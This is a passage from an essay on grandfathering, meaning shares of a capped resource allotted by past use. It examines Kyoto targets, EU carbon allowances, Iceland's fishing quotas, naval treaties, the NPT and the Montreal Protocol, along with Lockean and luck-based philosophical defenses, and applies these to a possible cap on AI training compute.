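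The European Union divided its own emissions limit differently, giving poorer members room to grow. It let Portugal's emissions rise 27 percent above the base year and required Germany and Denmark to cut theirs by 21 percent.

The Kyoto Protocol's base year, 1990, was seven years in the past when countries agreed on it, so no country could raise its emissions to get a larger share. But it also predated the collapse of Soviet industry. By the late 1990s, Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third and Ukraine's by more than half, yet both received allowances for their full 1990 level. Critics called the surplus "hot air". Former communist countries could also choose a different base year. Poland and Bulgaria chose 1988, and Hungary chose the average of 1985 to 1987.

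Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016) that all 36 full participants complied, and that together they emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their allowances permitted. An estimated 2.2 billion tonnes of that was hot air.

Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, the latecomers, and the United States, the largest incumbent, objected. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol in 2001 for both reasons. The United States thus turned down a share equal to 93 percent of its 1990 emissions, which was more than a rule based on population would have given it.

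Past emissions also gave countries bargaining power. The Protocol could enter into force only once industrialized countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had joined. Without the United States, which accounted for 36 percent, the others needed Russia's 17 percent. Russia ratified in 2004. Its surplus allowances were presumably an attraction, but the European Union had also just agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, so it is hard to say how much the surplus mattered.

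The Kyoto Protocol's shares lasted for one period. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined new targets. For the countries that accepted targets for 2013 to 2020, an amendment agreed in Doha in 2012 capped each new allowance, which was based on 1990 emissions, at eight times the country's average annual emissions in 2008–10. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus protested. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and there is no total to divide.

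### Free carbon allowances for European companies

The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covered power stations and large factories. Each allowance permitted one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies could trade them. The law required governments to give away at least 95 percent of the allowances in 2005–07 and at least 90 percent in 2008–12. Each government wrote its own plan, usually based on each installation's recent emissions, and there was no common base period. Germany used 2000–02, for example, and Britain used 1998–2003. *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices* (Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer, 2008) reports that installations usually received almost all the allowances they needed for free in 2005–07.

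Many companies received more allowances than they needed. In spring 2006, the first verified figures showed that emissions in 2005 had been about 80 million tonnes, or 4 percent, below the number of allowances. Within weeks, the price of an allowance fell from about €30 to less than half that. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies could not carry allowances over into the next period.

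Companies that face a carbon price may cut their emissions and have allowances left over, so a surplus does not prove that governments gave away too many. In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008), Ellerman and Buchner concluded that governments had given away too many and companies had also cut emissions. They estimated the cuts at roughly 50 to 100 million tonnes a year, although nobody can observe what companies would have emitted without the system.

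Governments also kept a reserve of free allowances for new installations, usually a few percent of the total, so latecomers did not have to buy all their allowances from competitors. But some governments, including Germany's, gave a new coal plant more allowances than a new gas plant, which rewarded companies for building the dirtier one. Most governments also took allowances away when a plant closed, which gave companies a reason to keep old plants running.

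The best-known effect was on electricity prices. A company that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so using it costs the company the allowance's market price. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) works through the consequences. When allowances cost €20 a tonne, a typical coal plant emitting 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses €17 worth for each megawatt-hour, and a modern gas plant emitting 0.48 tonnes uses €9.60 worth. In a competitive market, companies add these amounts to the price they ask for electricity. Suppose a coal plant sets the market price, the price rises by the full €17, and a coal company receives nine-tenths of its allowances for free. The company then earns €17 more per megawatt-hour, pays €1.70 for the remaining allowances, and is €15.30 better off.

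Sijm and colleagues used 2005 prices to test whether this was happening in Germany and the Netherlands. Most of their estimates imply that companies passed on between 60 and 100 percent of the value of the allowances. The exact figures are uncertain. The estimate for German peak hours was 117 percent, which probably includes the effect of rising gas prices. For Dutch peak hours, the estimate was 38 percent using data up to July and 78 percent using the whole year.

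They also modeled the profits of power companies in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, assuming an allowance price of €20 and 90 percent free allocation. The table gives the annual change in profits in billions of euros. In the "strategic" scenarios, large producers have enough market power to raise prices.

| Scenario | If companies bought all allowances | Added by free allowances | Total |
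|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, demand fixed | +5.9 | +7.7 | +13.6 |
| Competitive, demand falls as prices rise | +1.7 | +6.3 | +8.0 |
| Strategic, demand falls slightly | −0.1 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Strategic, demand falls more | −0.5 | +5.3 | +4.8 |

In the competitive scenarios, the industry would have gained even if it had bought every allowance, because nuclear plants and other low-carbon producers sold electricity at the higher price without paying for carbon. In the worst scenario for the industry, a tenth of the free allowances would have covered its loss.

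Some companies, though, would have lost money without free allowances, especially those that relied on coal. In the model's competitive scenario with fixed demand, their combined loss would have been about €250 million, counting each country's small producers as one company. The free allowances were worth about thirty times as much. In the last scenario in the table, the combined loss was about €2.2 billion, two-fifths of the value of the free allowances. Sijm and colleagues state that every company gained once its free allowances were included, but their figures for the last scenario show modest losses for two, one of them the group of small French producers.

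The model assumes a fixed set of power plants, so it describes only the first years of a carbon price, before companies build new ones. Sijm and colleagues treat the numbers as orders of magnitude, but the gap between losses and relief is large enough that it would remain even if the numbers were considerably wrong.

According to Sijm and colleagues, a main purpose of free allocation was to win the support of large emitters. It helped get the system started, but governments later reduced it. Since 2013, power companies have had to buy most of their allowances at auction, with temporary exceptions for some poorer member states. Factories continued to receive free allowances, but the amount depended on a benchmark set at the average emissions per unit of product of the cleanest tenth of installations. The European Union also set aside 5 percent of all allowances for new entrants. Under a 2023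 reform, free allowances for steel, cement and several other products are due to end by 2034.

If AI training allowances were tradable, a cloud company that received them for free could likewise charge customers for them at market value. A developer that rents chips would then pay about as much for training capacity as if the cloud company had bought the allowances at auction.

### Iceland's permanent fishing quotas

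Iceland introduced quotas for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish in 1984. Until 1990, each vessel's quota depended on its catches in 1980–83, according to ICSF (2021), an international organization that supports small-scale fishers. Owners could not divide a quota or permanently separate it from the vessel, unless they lost the vessel or sold it abroad. The local council and trade unions had to approve any transfer that reduced their municipality's total quota. Quota sales were fairly rare.

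A 1990 law made the shares permanent and much easier to trade. Anyone who had fished in the early 1980s now had an asset to sell or lease, and anyone who wanted to start fishing had to buy or lease from them. *A decade of ITQ-management in Icelandic fisheries* (Eythórsson 2000) found that the allocation was still controversial after ten years, and that much of the dispute was about how income was divided between vessel owners and crews and what happened to villages with little quota.

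In 1998, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that the restrictions on who could get a fishing permit violated the constitutional principle of equality. Parliament responded by making permits widely available, but a permit was of little use without a quota. In 2000, the court upheld the quotas themselves.

Two fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, had a boat and a permit, but the authorities refused them a free quota, and leasing one was ruinously expensive. In 2001 they told the government that they would fish without a quota, and they did. A court fined them, and the Supreme Court upheld their conviction. They then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

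The Committee agreed with them in its views of October 24, 2007. It accepted that protecting fish stocks was a legitimate aim, that every quota system favors its holders to some extent, and that recent catches might have been a reasonable basis for a temporary measure. But it objected to making the privilege permanent. Icelandic law described the fishing grounds as the common property of the nation, yet the original holders could sell or lease quotas they no longer used at market prices instead of returning them to the state for fair reallocation. The Committee found that Iceland had not shown this design was reasonable and had therefore violated article 26 of the Covenant, which guarantees equality before the law. Some members dissented.

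The decision concerned the system's "particular design" and did not rule out grandfathering in general. Shares based on past catches would have avoided most of the Committee's criticism if they had expired, or had returned to the state when the holder stopped fishing.

The UN Human Rights Committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system. Its *Follow‑up Jurisprudence* (2008) records that Iceland refused to pay them because it feared that everyone who owned a boat without a quota would make the same claim. Iceland also argued that it could not dismantle the system in six months, and that it might have to compensate quota holders if it took their quotas back. It did not rule out taking them back without compensation, since under the fisheries law catch entitlements were neither property nor irrevocable. The Supreme Court declined to reopen the criminal case.

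At a meeting in July 2008, two members of the Committee disagreed about what it had asked for. Ivan Shearer recalled that it had called for radical changes, while Michael O'Flaherty recalled that it had only requested a review.

A new Icelandic government announced in 2009 that it would recall fishing rights and reallocate them over 20 years. It never did, but the Government of Iceland's *Fifth periodic report of States parties* (2010) describes two changes that helped latecomers. From June 2009, people without quotas could fish near the coast within a common limit, which the government planned to set at 6,000 tonnes a year. In March 2010, parliament let the minister offer up to 2,000 extra tonnes of lumpfish for a fee instead of giving them to existing holders for free. Because incumbents gave up nothing to make room for latecomers, the total rose, and critics objected that this put the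 catch about 80 percent above the scientific recommendation.

In 2012, the Committee stopped following the case. Government of Iceland (2012) reported that the Committee considered its recommendation partly satisfied, while the Icelandic Human Rights Centre described the Committee's verdict as "satisfactory". The coastal fishery has since grown. In June 2026, the responsible minister raised its cod limit from 10,650 to 13,350 tonnes and its limit for all species to 14,700 tonnes (Skessuhorn, *Strandveiðikvótinn aukinn um 2700 tonn*, 2026). That is well over twice the amount the government planned in 2010, though still a small part of Iceland's catch.

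The dispute has shifted to how much quota holders should pay. They owe the state a fee of 33 percent of fishing profits. Many fishing companies sell their catch to processing plants they also own, and the government concluded that these sale prices were too low, which reduced the fee. A law passed in July 2025 values the fish at market prices instead. WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports that the government expected this to bring in up to 10 billion krónur on top of the existing 10.2 billion. Parliament passed the law by 34 votes to 23 after 160 hours of debate, the longest in its history. The Speaker ended the debate by invoking a rule that nobody had used for decades, according to Iceland Monitor's *Parliament adjournment confirmed* (2025).

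The industry argues that the higher fee will reduce investment, but the law only took effect in November 2025, so it is too early to tell. In *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári* (Gunnarsson 2026), the head of the fishing company Brim complains that the fee actually fell in 2026 and is so unpredictable that nobody dares to invest. The original shares have survived for more than four decades, but their holders have had little certainty about the shares' value.

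### Battleships after the First World War

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and fix their fleets in proportion to existing strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 added France and Italy. It listed the ships that each country could keep and set a limit on total tonnage for the fleets that would eventually replace them:

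| Country | Tonnage kept in 1922 | Long-term limit | Limit as share of US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 33% |

The limits roughly followed the existing fleets, with some political adjustments. Britain gave up its lead over the United States, and Italy won equality with France.

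Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. Its delegates disputed Hughes's method of measuring existing strength, which counted ships under construction, and refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship that the American plan treated as unfinished. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The dispute over whether one ship was finished by the base date thus led to four more battleships, although the United States and Britain had to give up six older ones when these were finished.

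The final ratio depended on more than existing fleets. Japan accepted 60 percent partly because it could not afford a building race, with the navy already taking about a third of the national budget. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent, which gave Hughes an advantage in the negotiations.

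The Washington treaty stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, and countries began to compete in those instead. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70 percent in lighter ships, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers thought this was too little. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another conference after the other countries refused to accept an equal upper limit.

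Resentment of the unequal ratio helped the Japanese navy's hardliners defeat the officers who had supported the treaty. But Japan was preparing to expand by force, and might have left even if the treaty had given it 70 percent. It had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and its civilian governments were losing control of the armed forces.

The treaty made no provision for new naval powers. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's navy separately, and the Soviet Union had not attended the conference.

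### The five recognized nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two groups based on past possession of nuclear weapons. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. The cutoff had passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to meet it. The treaty sets no limit on how many weapons these five states may have and bars all other members from having any.

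The other members received promises in return. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that this includes an obligation to conclude the negotiations. Article VI does not specify how many weapons anyone must give up, or by when.

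Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no other country can gain the status of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless members amend the treaty's definition, and each of the five can block an amendment. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, so it has stayed outside, as have Pakistan and Israel. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

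The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered France and China the same privileged status as recognized nuclear-weapon states that it gave the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but both waited until 1992 to join. Non-nuclear states proved more willing. Almost every country is now a member, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Many states without nuclear weapons have since lost patience with the bargain. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly because of the end of the Cold War and treaties between Washington and Moscow. Critics see little sign that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states intend to give up their weapons entirely. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, which none of the nuclear-armed states has joined.

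Researchers also dispute whether the NPT has kept the number of nuclear powers low, because countries that did not want the bomb were the most likely to sign. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this with a statistical model of countries' decisions to join, and they still found that membership made a weapons program less likely. The correction depends on how well the model captures why countries join, and American security guarantees and pressure also discouraged many of the same countries from seeking weapons.

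### More time for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, initially grandfathered rich countries' use. Each had to freeze its use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at its 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, so countries that had used more in 1986 could continue to use more.

The Montreal Protocol made an exception for factories that were not finished in 1986. A country could add their production to its baseline if it had begun or contracted for them before September 16, 1987, and had provided for them in national legislation before January 1, 1987. It had to complete them by the end of 1990, and the added production could not raise its use above 0.5 kilograms per person. Negotiators wrote this exception for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new plants. Owners of half-built data centers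 might ask for a similar exception under a training cap.

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay the controls for ten years to meet its basic domestic needs. Its baseline for CFCs then depended on its use in 1995–97, not 1986, so it could increase its use in the meantime.

The limits were still unequal. Americans used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person in 1986, and half of that would have been more than the 0.3 kilograms per person that the Protocol allowed a developing country during its grace period. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990, the members agreed to end the use of CFCs and created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They planned to spend $160 million over three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

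Rich countries stopped almost all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Once the limit was zero, the old shares had no further effect, and latecomers no longer had to fear being permanently behind. Every state has now joined the Montreal Protocol.

The grace period and the fund were only part of the reason for this. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell at a profit, the industry was small compared with energy or computing, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. But the fund did address the stated objection of China and India, which had asked for money and technology.

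The United States divided its permitted CFC production among existing companies according to their 1986 output, so they would profit as the chemicals became scarcer and more expensive. Congress imposed a tax from 1990, partly to capture that windfall. A government can therefore give away the initial shares and still recover some of their value for the public.

### Why some shares lasted longer than others

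Iceland's fishing quotas have outlasted the Washington ratios and the Kyoto targets, although a UN body found the quotas discriminatory. One reason is that the fishermen who objected, Haraldsson and Sveinsson, could not opt out, because the state could fine them for fishing without a quota. A country that objects to its treaty share can withdraw after a notice period, which is two years under the Washington treaty, one year under Kyoto and three months under the NPT. A global training cap would be just as open to withdrawal, unless the other members could punish a country for leaving.

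The pace of change also matters. The Washington treaty let countries replace a battleship only after 20 years, and for much of that time the ratios bore some relation to the ships that existed. Kyoto's baseline was badly out of date for Russia and Ukraine before the first commitment period began. AI compute changes much faster than either fleets or emissions did, as the seventeenfold growth in OpenAI's compute over two years suggests, so shares based on a fixed date could soon bear little relation to anyone's needs or holdings.

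Latecomers have accepted inferior terms under several of these agreements. The Montreal Protocol gave them fixed deadlines and funding, and it kept its members. The NPT gave them a promise to pursue disarmament, with no deadline. It has also kept nearly all of its members, but resentment has grown. The difference in resentment may have as much to do with the difference between refrigerants and nuclear weapons as with the terms.

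These cases are also a poor sample for judging whether grandfathering gets agreements signed. They include only limits that governments adopted, so they would leave out negotiations that failed because latecomers rejected such shares. They do show that incumbents may stay out even when the rule favors them, as the United States did with Kyoto and as France and China did for many years with the NPT.

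## Does using a resource first give a right to go on using it?

Governments that divided emissions, fish or battleships by past use mostly did so to get an agreement, and few philosophers think the results were fair. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, starts from a 2009 remark by the political philosopher Simon Caney that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. On the usual view, giving rich countries larger emission rights is like making concessions to the Mafia, which are unfair but may prevent a bloodbath.

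Kamminga (2020) quotes two objections from Caney in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*. Caney argued that grandfathering would trap poor countries in poverty, since people in China and India would get far smaller emission rights than Europeans or North Americans. He also argued that it would reward countries for the behavior that caused the problem.

A few philosophers have since defended a limited version. Bovens appeals to the way people come to own land, Rudolf Schuessler to bad luck, and Menno Kamminga to invention. In *What is grandfathering?* (2012), Knight argues only that, counting up from zero emissions, an extra unit of emission rights adds more to welfare if it goes to a high emitter than to a low one. E-IR's *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* reports that other authors have overwhelmingly rejected Bovens's and Knight's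 accounts, but two of the three works it cites for this appeared before Bovens's paper.

### From a plot of land to a share of the atmosphere

John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, tried to explain how someone could come to own land that had been open to everyone. In Bovens's simplified version, nobody manages the land or gets much from it at first. Then some people fence off plots and farm them. They may do so only if they leave "enough and as good" for others, which Bovens takes to mean that nobody ends up worse off, and they may take no more than they can put to good use.

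Some people want large farms, some want small ones, and others would rather work for wages. Eventually so little land is left that fencing off more would harm someone. Fencing then stops, and everyone keeps what they have. The result is unequal, but Bovens sees nothing unfair in how it came about.

He then replaces land with the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without harmful warming. Almost nobody used this capacity before industrialization. Entrepreneurs then began to use it in differing amounts, at first without harming anyone. By the same reasoning, once any further use would cause harm, each country could continue at its existing level but would have to buy the right to emit more from another country.

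In the grandfathering formula, *A = C × h/H*, *h* is then a country's emissions on the day of closure. The cap *C* equals *H*, the world's emissions on that day, so *A = h* and no country has to cut its emissions.

Bovens admits that this argument is close to laughable as it stands. But many people find it at least somewhat appealing when it is applied to land, and he asks what makes the atmosphere different.

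One difference is that the air, unlike farmland, can't be fenced off. Bovens answers with the example of a lake. Fishers buy rods, trawlers or whole fleets and catch different amounts, without harming anyone or wasting fish. None of them can keep a new boat off the water, yet when stocks run short it seems reasonable to give each a quota based on past catches. Quotas suit the lake better than fenced sections because the fish move around. They suit the atmosphere better still, because Pittsburgh uses a great deal of the world's capacity to absorb emissions but sits under only a small patch of sky. On this account, the lack of a fence affects the form of a user's claim, not whether the user has one.

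Emissions also differ from fishing in whom they harm. An upstream fisher who takes too much leaves less for fishers downstream, whereas excessive emissions flood Tuvalu, whose people may not want to emit anything. Bovens imagines plentiful farmland that people from a nearby city visit at weekends. If more farms would spoil it for the visitors, the authorities could ban new ones, and he thinks they would normally leave existing farms alone. A limit that protects outsiders can therefore create the same kind of scarcity as a shortage of land.

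### When people find the limit too late

*In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Neumayer, 2000) had already dismissed the idea that rich countries had acquired "squatter's rights" in the atmosphere. Neumayer pointed out that even Robert Nozick, the American libertarian who revived Locke's theory in the 1970s, allowed people to appropriate something only if this did not worsen the situation of others, and global warming clearly does worsen it.

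The objection defeats any claim to continue at today's level, but Bovens defends a narrower one. The first steam engine in England made nobody in Tuvalu worse off, so there was probably a period when emitters met Locke's condition. Only emissions from that period support a claim, and countries may have to make amends for the emissions they added later.

Each country's share depends heavily on the base date. Suppose the atmosphere can safely absorb 10 units of emissions a year. When emissions reached that limit, country A emitted 8 units and country B emitted 2. Nobody noticed that the limit had been reached, and today A emits 12 and B emits 18. Dividing the 10 units in proportion to present emissions would give A 4 and B 6, while using emissions from when the limit was reached would give A 8 and B 2. Bovens's argument supports only the 8–2 division, and only as a starting point, so it doesn't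 justify a treaty's choice of any other base date.

Bovens says he does not know when the safe period ended. He suggests that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then, apart from the growth of some emerging economies, but he gives little evidence for this.

To show that early use should still count, Bovens describes fruit growers who discover that their orchards, which vary in size, draw on a water source that cannot support them all. They have to cut back. Bovens doubts that everyone in the area, fruit grower or not, should suddenly get an equal share of the water. He would ask more of the wealthy and perhaps reverse recent expansions, but would also give some weight to what people invested while there was enough water. The European Union similarly considers countries' dependence on fishing when it sets quotas.

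Neither Bovens nor Neumayer thinks that ignorance makes harmful use legitimate. Bovens says that emissions past the limit were illicit even before anyone could be blamed for them. Neumayer goes further and counts everything a country emitted above an equal share per person as a debt, whether or not it was harmful at the time. Leaving aside the gases that nature gradually removes, his rule gives a country

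**A = C × p/P − D/N**

where *p/P* is its share of world population, *D* is its debt and *N* is the number of years it has to repay. A country with 4 percent of the world's people would receive 4 units of a 100-unit cap. If it owed 20 units and had ten years to repay them, it would get 2. Past use lowers its allowance, the reverse of grandfathering.

Bovens treats the atmosphere as originally open to anyone who could use it harmlessly, whereas Neumayer argues that because it belonged to nobody, everyone should receive an equal share, wherever and whenever they live. If Neumayer is right, early British factory owners were already using up other people's shares, even though they harmed no one. Bovens's examples make his starting point more plausible, but more examples of the same kind won't persuade someone who thinks that Locke's farmers owed the landless something from the beginning.

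### The last well and the boating lake

Suppose Americans emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians before climate change was a threat. Bovens thinks it would border on "moral madness" to fix the two groups' emission rights at that ratio forever. He therefore spends the second half of his paper limiting his argument.

Some limits on a first user's claim come from outside Locke's theory. People need a decent minimum to live on, latecomers never had a chance to claim anything, and some allocations would be hugely inefficient. Bovens thinks early use should count alongside these concerns, with no formula for weighing them. This is close to what Knight calls moderate grandfathering, in which past use gives a pro tanto reason for a larger share, one that other reasons can outweigh.

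Another limit comes from the theory itself. Nozick imagined several people who own wells, all of which run dry except one. The owner of that well can now charge a ruinous price for water. Nozick thought this might be acceptable if the well survived because its owner took better care of it than the other owners did of theirs, but not if the owner was lucky. So leaving enough and as good for others seems to matter after people acquire property as well as when they acquire it.

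Bovens doesn't want to apply the condition strictly forever. Someone might take over an ugly piece of land, to the neighbors' relief, and turn it into a beautiful orchard. The neighbors might later prefer a public park there, but that doesn't entitle them to take the orchard. He concludes that owners lose their rights only when their continued ownership places a heavy burden on others or when they seriously neglect the property. The two can combine. During a severe housing shortage, for instance, even a short vacancy may weaken an owner's claim against squatters.

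Bovens then compares emissions with recreational boating. A lake becomes crowded around 1960, so the authorities license the existing boats and issue no more licenses. Newcomers have to buy a license from a current owner. Bovens finds this broadly acceptable, because those who miss out can visit another lake or take up another hobby. If governments had frozen emissions in the same way, countries without industry might have stayed too poor to buy the permits they needed to escape poverty. This would have violated Locke's condition badly enough to require a correction.

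Good stewardship supports the incumbents' claim only for a while, because the owner whose hard work saved the well can appeal to it but an heir who spends his days surfing cannot. Bovens concludes that emission rights should start out unequal and steadily converge. In the meantime, negotiators would also have to consider pollution beyond the safe limit, poverty, poor countries' need to develop, and waste by rich consumers and dirty industries.

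Knight objects to the starting point, a right to take unclaimed things. This right seems fair as long as everybody has it, but people born later find nothing left to take. What they have depends on what they inherit, which they did nothing to deserve. Knight also finds it absurd that "pumping out carbon" should by itself entitle anyone to pump out more. Kamminga calls this second point a caricature, because Bovens wants to respect productive investment and treats emissions as a by-product. That seems right, but it does not answer the complaint of those born later. Bovens's only reply to them is that other concerns will eventually outweigh the early claims.

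### Which arguments reach the permission to train?

Chips in some ways fit Locke's theory better than air does. People made them, companies paid for them, and a guard can keep strangers out of a data center. These facts support ownership of the chips, but a cap makes something else scarce: the amount of training the world can do without exceeding the danger states are willing to accept. McLaughlin (2024) similarly describes the world's "emissions sink" as a single resource with a limited capacity to take up gases within an acceptable threshold. No chip owner made the world's capacity for safe training or bought it from anyone.

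Caney's *Just Emissions* likewise separates the fair distribution of emission permits from the fair distribution of emissions, because the two differ once people can trade permits. An owner who proves title to their chips has shown that nobody may steal them, but still needs an argument for a share of the training permits.

Bovens's argument does cover the permission to train, because his fishers claim part of the lake's yield and not just their own boats. Applied to AI, it would let developers claim a right to continue the amount of training they did productively before the total across all developers became dangerous. This claim depends on past use rather than holdings, so a company that used its chips only to choose advertisements would have no claim, just as a trawler that never left the harbor earns no quota. A fisher who charters a boat normally keeps the catch, so OpenAI would presumably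 hold the claim from the training it did on Microsoft's chips.

It is also uncertain whether early training used up any of the scarce capacity. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, but thousands of small training runs might add almost nothing to the danger if it comes mainly from the most capable models. A driver who has often crossed a weak bridge in a light van has no special claim to cross it in a heavy truck. Training runs of the same size can also produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so it is hard to say how much of the safe total each developer had been using.

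Schuessler, quoted by Kamminga, raises a related objection to Bovens. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions hardly renews itself, so using it is more like eating a cake than fishing in a lake. Someone who has eaten a fair share while others have barely started cannot demand to go on eating at the same speed. An annual training cap resembles the lake in that states issue new allowances every year, but models and training methods outlast the year that produced them. If danger builds up as they accumulate, the cap also resembles the cake, and the developers that have already trained the most have used the largest share of a limited total.

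If total training is the right thing to limit, though, Bovens's argument works best when states freeze training at its present level just before the total becomes dangerous. If they set the cap lower, they presumably think that some present training is already excessive, and only training from before the total became excessive would support a claim. If states decided that the danger began at the end of 2023, that cutoff would exclude most of the recent growth, including the seventeenfold rise in OpenAI's compute over the next two years.

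Locke's story also requires that newcomers were free to take a share while enough remained. The American government has restricted China's access to leading AI chips since 2022, so Chinese developers did not simply choose to take less. An American company may have bought its chips honestly, but the division of training between the two countries doesn't have the innocent history of Bovens's farms.

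Whether a grandfathered cap would resemble the boating lake or the last well depends on what people without allowances could still get. They could download models such as DeepSeek-R1 and might rent better ones. If several companies competed to serve them, their loss could be much smaller than that of a country barred from industrializing. But if a few incumbents held nearly all the training rights and could refuse customers or charge what they liked, latecomers would be much like the villagers at the well.

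### Can a harmless beginning support a claim later?

If someone's use of a resource was harmless at first, they did nothing wrong then, but that doesn't show they earned a right to continue. For example, the first ten wood stoves in a valley might bother nobody, while a hundred make the air unhealthy. The old stoves now give off the same smoke as the new ones, so removing any one of them would help equally.

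The ten oldest households may still have some claim to keep their stoves, especially if they built their homes around them and have no other heating. A household that also has a heat pump could hardly object to giving up wood, however early it started burning it. Claims in these cases seem to depend on how much people invested and how much they need to continue. Bovens also relies on investment, which brings him closer to Knight's concern with welfare than their disagreement about Locke suggests. If investment and dependence matter most, someone who invested heavily a year after the limit, with no way of knowing about it, may have nearly as good a case as someone who invested a year before it.

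An AI developer's dependence on its chips is fairly weak evidence of a claim to keep training with them, because the chips can serve customers instead if there is enough demand. Chips also become obsolete within years, unlike a cleared field, which can feed a family for generations. A company that replaces its chips after training has become dangerous is making a new investment, and the fact that its old training runs were harmless does little to support a claim to train on the new chips.

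Earlier use can still support a claim in some cases, such as when a small laboratory has spent years on harmless research that it cannot finish without a modest amount of training. It would be unfair to ignore that work just because other developers have since made the total amount of training dangerous. But this is a reason to let the laboratory finish its work, so it would not entitle a company with twenty times as many chips to twenty times the allowance.

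### Bad luck and time to adapt

*A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (Schuessler 2017) rejects the claim that industrial countries acquired a right to the atmosphere but agrees that they should not have to change overnight. Schuessler argues that the citizens of these countries suffered an external shock around 1990, when they learned that, through no fault of their own, they would have to change their way of life drastically. This was "brute bad luck," meaning bad luck that does not result from a gamble someone chose to take.

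Schuessler thinks that even fairly affluent people hit by such a shock should get time to adapt, though not compensation. Industrial countries could therefore cut their emissions in successive proportional steps from their level in a reference year such as 1990. According to Kamminga, Schuessler expects the need for this protection to shrink over time and also holds that everyone is entitled to basic resources and opportunities. In the hybrid formula, which gives past holdings a weight of *w*, a shrinking need for protection would mean starting with a high *w* and reducing it.

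Past emissions matter here only because they indicate how much people have to change, so Schuessler does not have to explain how anyone came to own part of the atmosphere. But people in poor countries also had bad luck when they learned in 1990 that they could not safely grow rich the way others had, and many of them had far less to fall back on. A concern for undeserved shocks therefore does not obviously favor those who had already industrialized. Schuessler's guarantee of basic resources would protect the poorest, but a country somewhat above that minimum could still lose its best chance of catching up.

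The argument also fits citizens better than chip owners. Someone born in a cold country with coal-fired power stations did not choose to depend on coal, whereas a company that buys a million chips is making a business decision and normally keeps the profit if it turns out well. A sudden cap could still be brute bad luck for the company's employees, or for a developer that had no reason to expect it.

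When the shock is undeserved, the argument supports a temporary permission to train, but chip holdings are a poor measure of how much relief a company needs. A cloud company might find inference customers for its chips within weeks. A start-up halfway through its first model, with rented chips and no product, might have no other business to turn to. Relief based on how hard it is to adapt would give the start-up more for its size than the cloud company, and perhaps for longer. Grandfathering by holdings would give the start-up nothing, because it owns no chips.

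### Claims based on invention

Kamminga agrees with critics that first come, first served is an unfair way to divide a resource. But he thinks both the critics and Bovens wrongly assume that fossil fuels and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases were already resources before people found ways to use them. Oil was of little use until people learned to drill for it and built engines that burned it. The atmosphere's absorptive capacity had no economic value until industry gave people a reason to use it.

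Kamminga draws on the economist Olivier Godard, who argues that this capacity was not yet scarce in 1920. The world had only 1.8 billion people, and they might still have developed other sources of energy. Godard therefore considers it a mistake to imagine that all humankind had always owned the capacity in equal shares.

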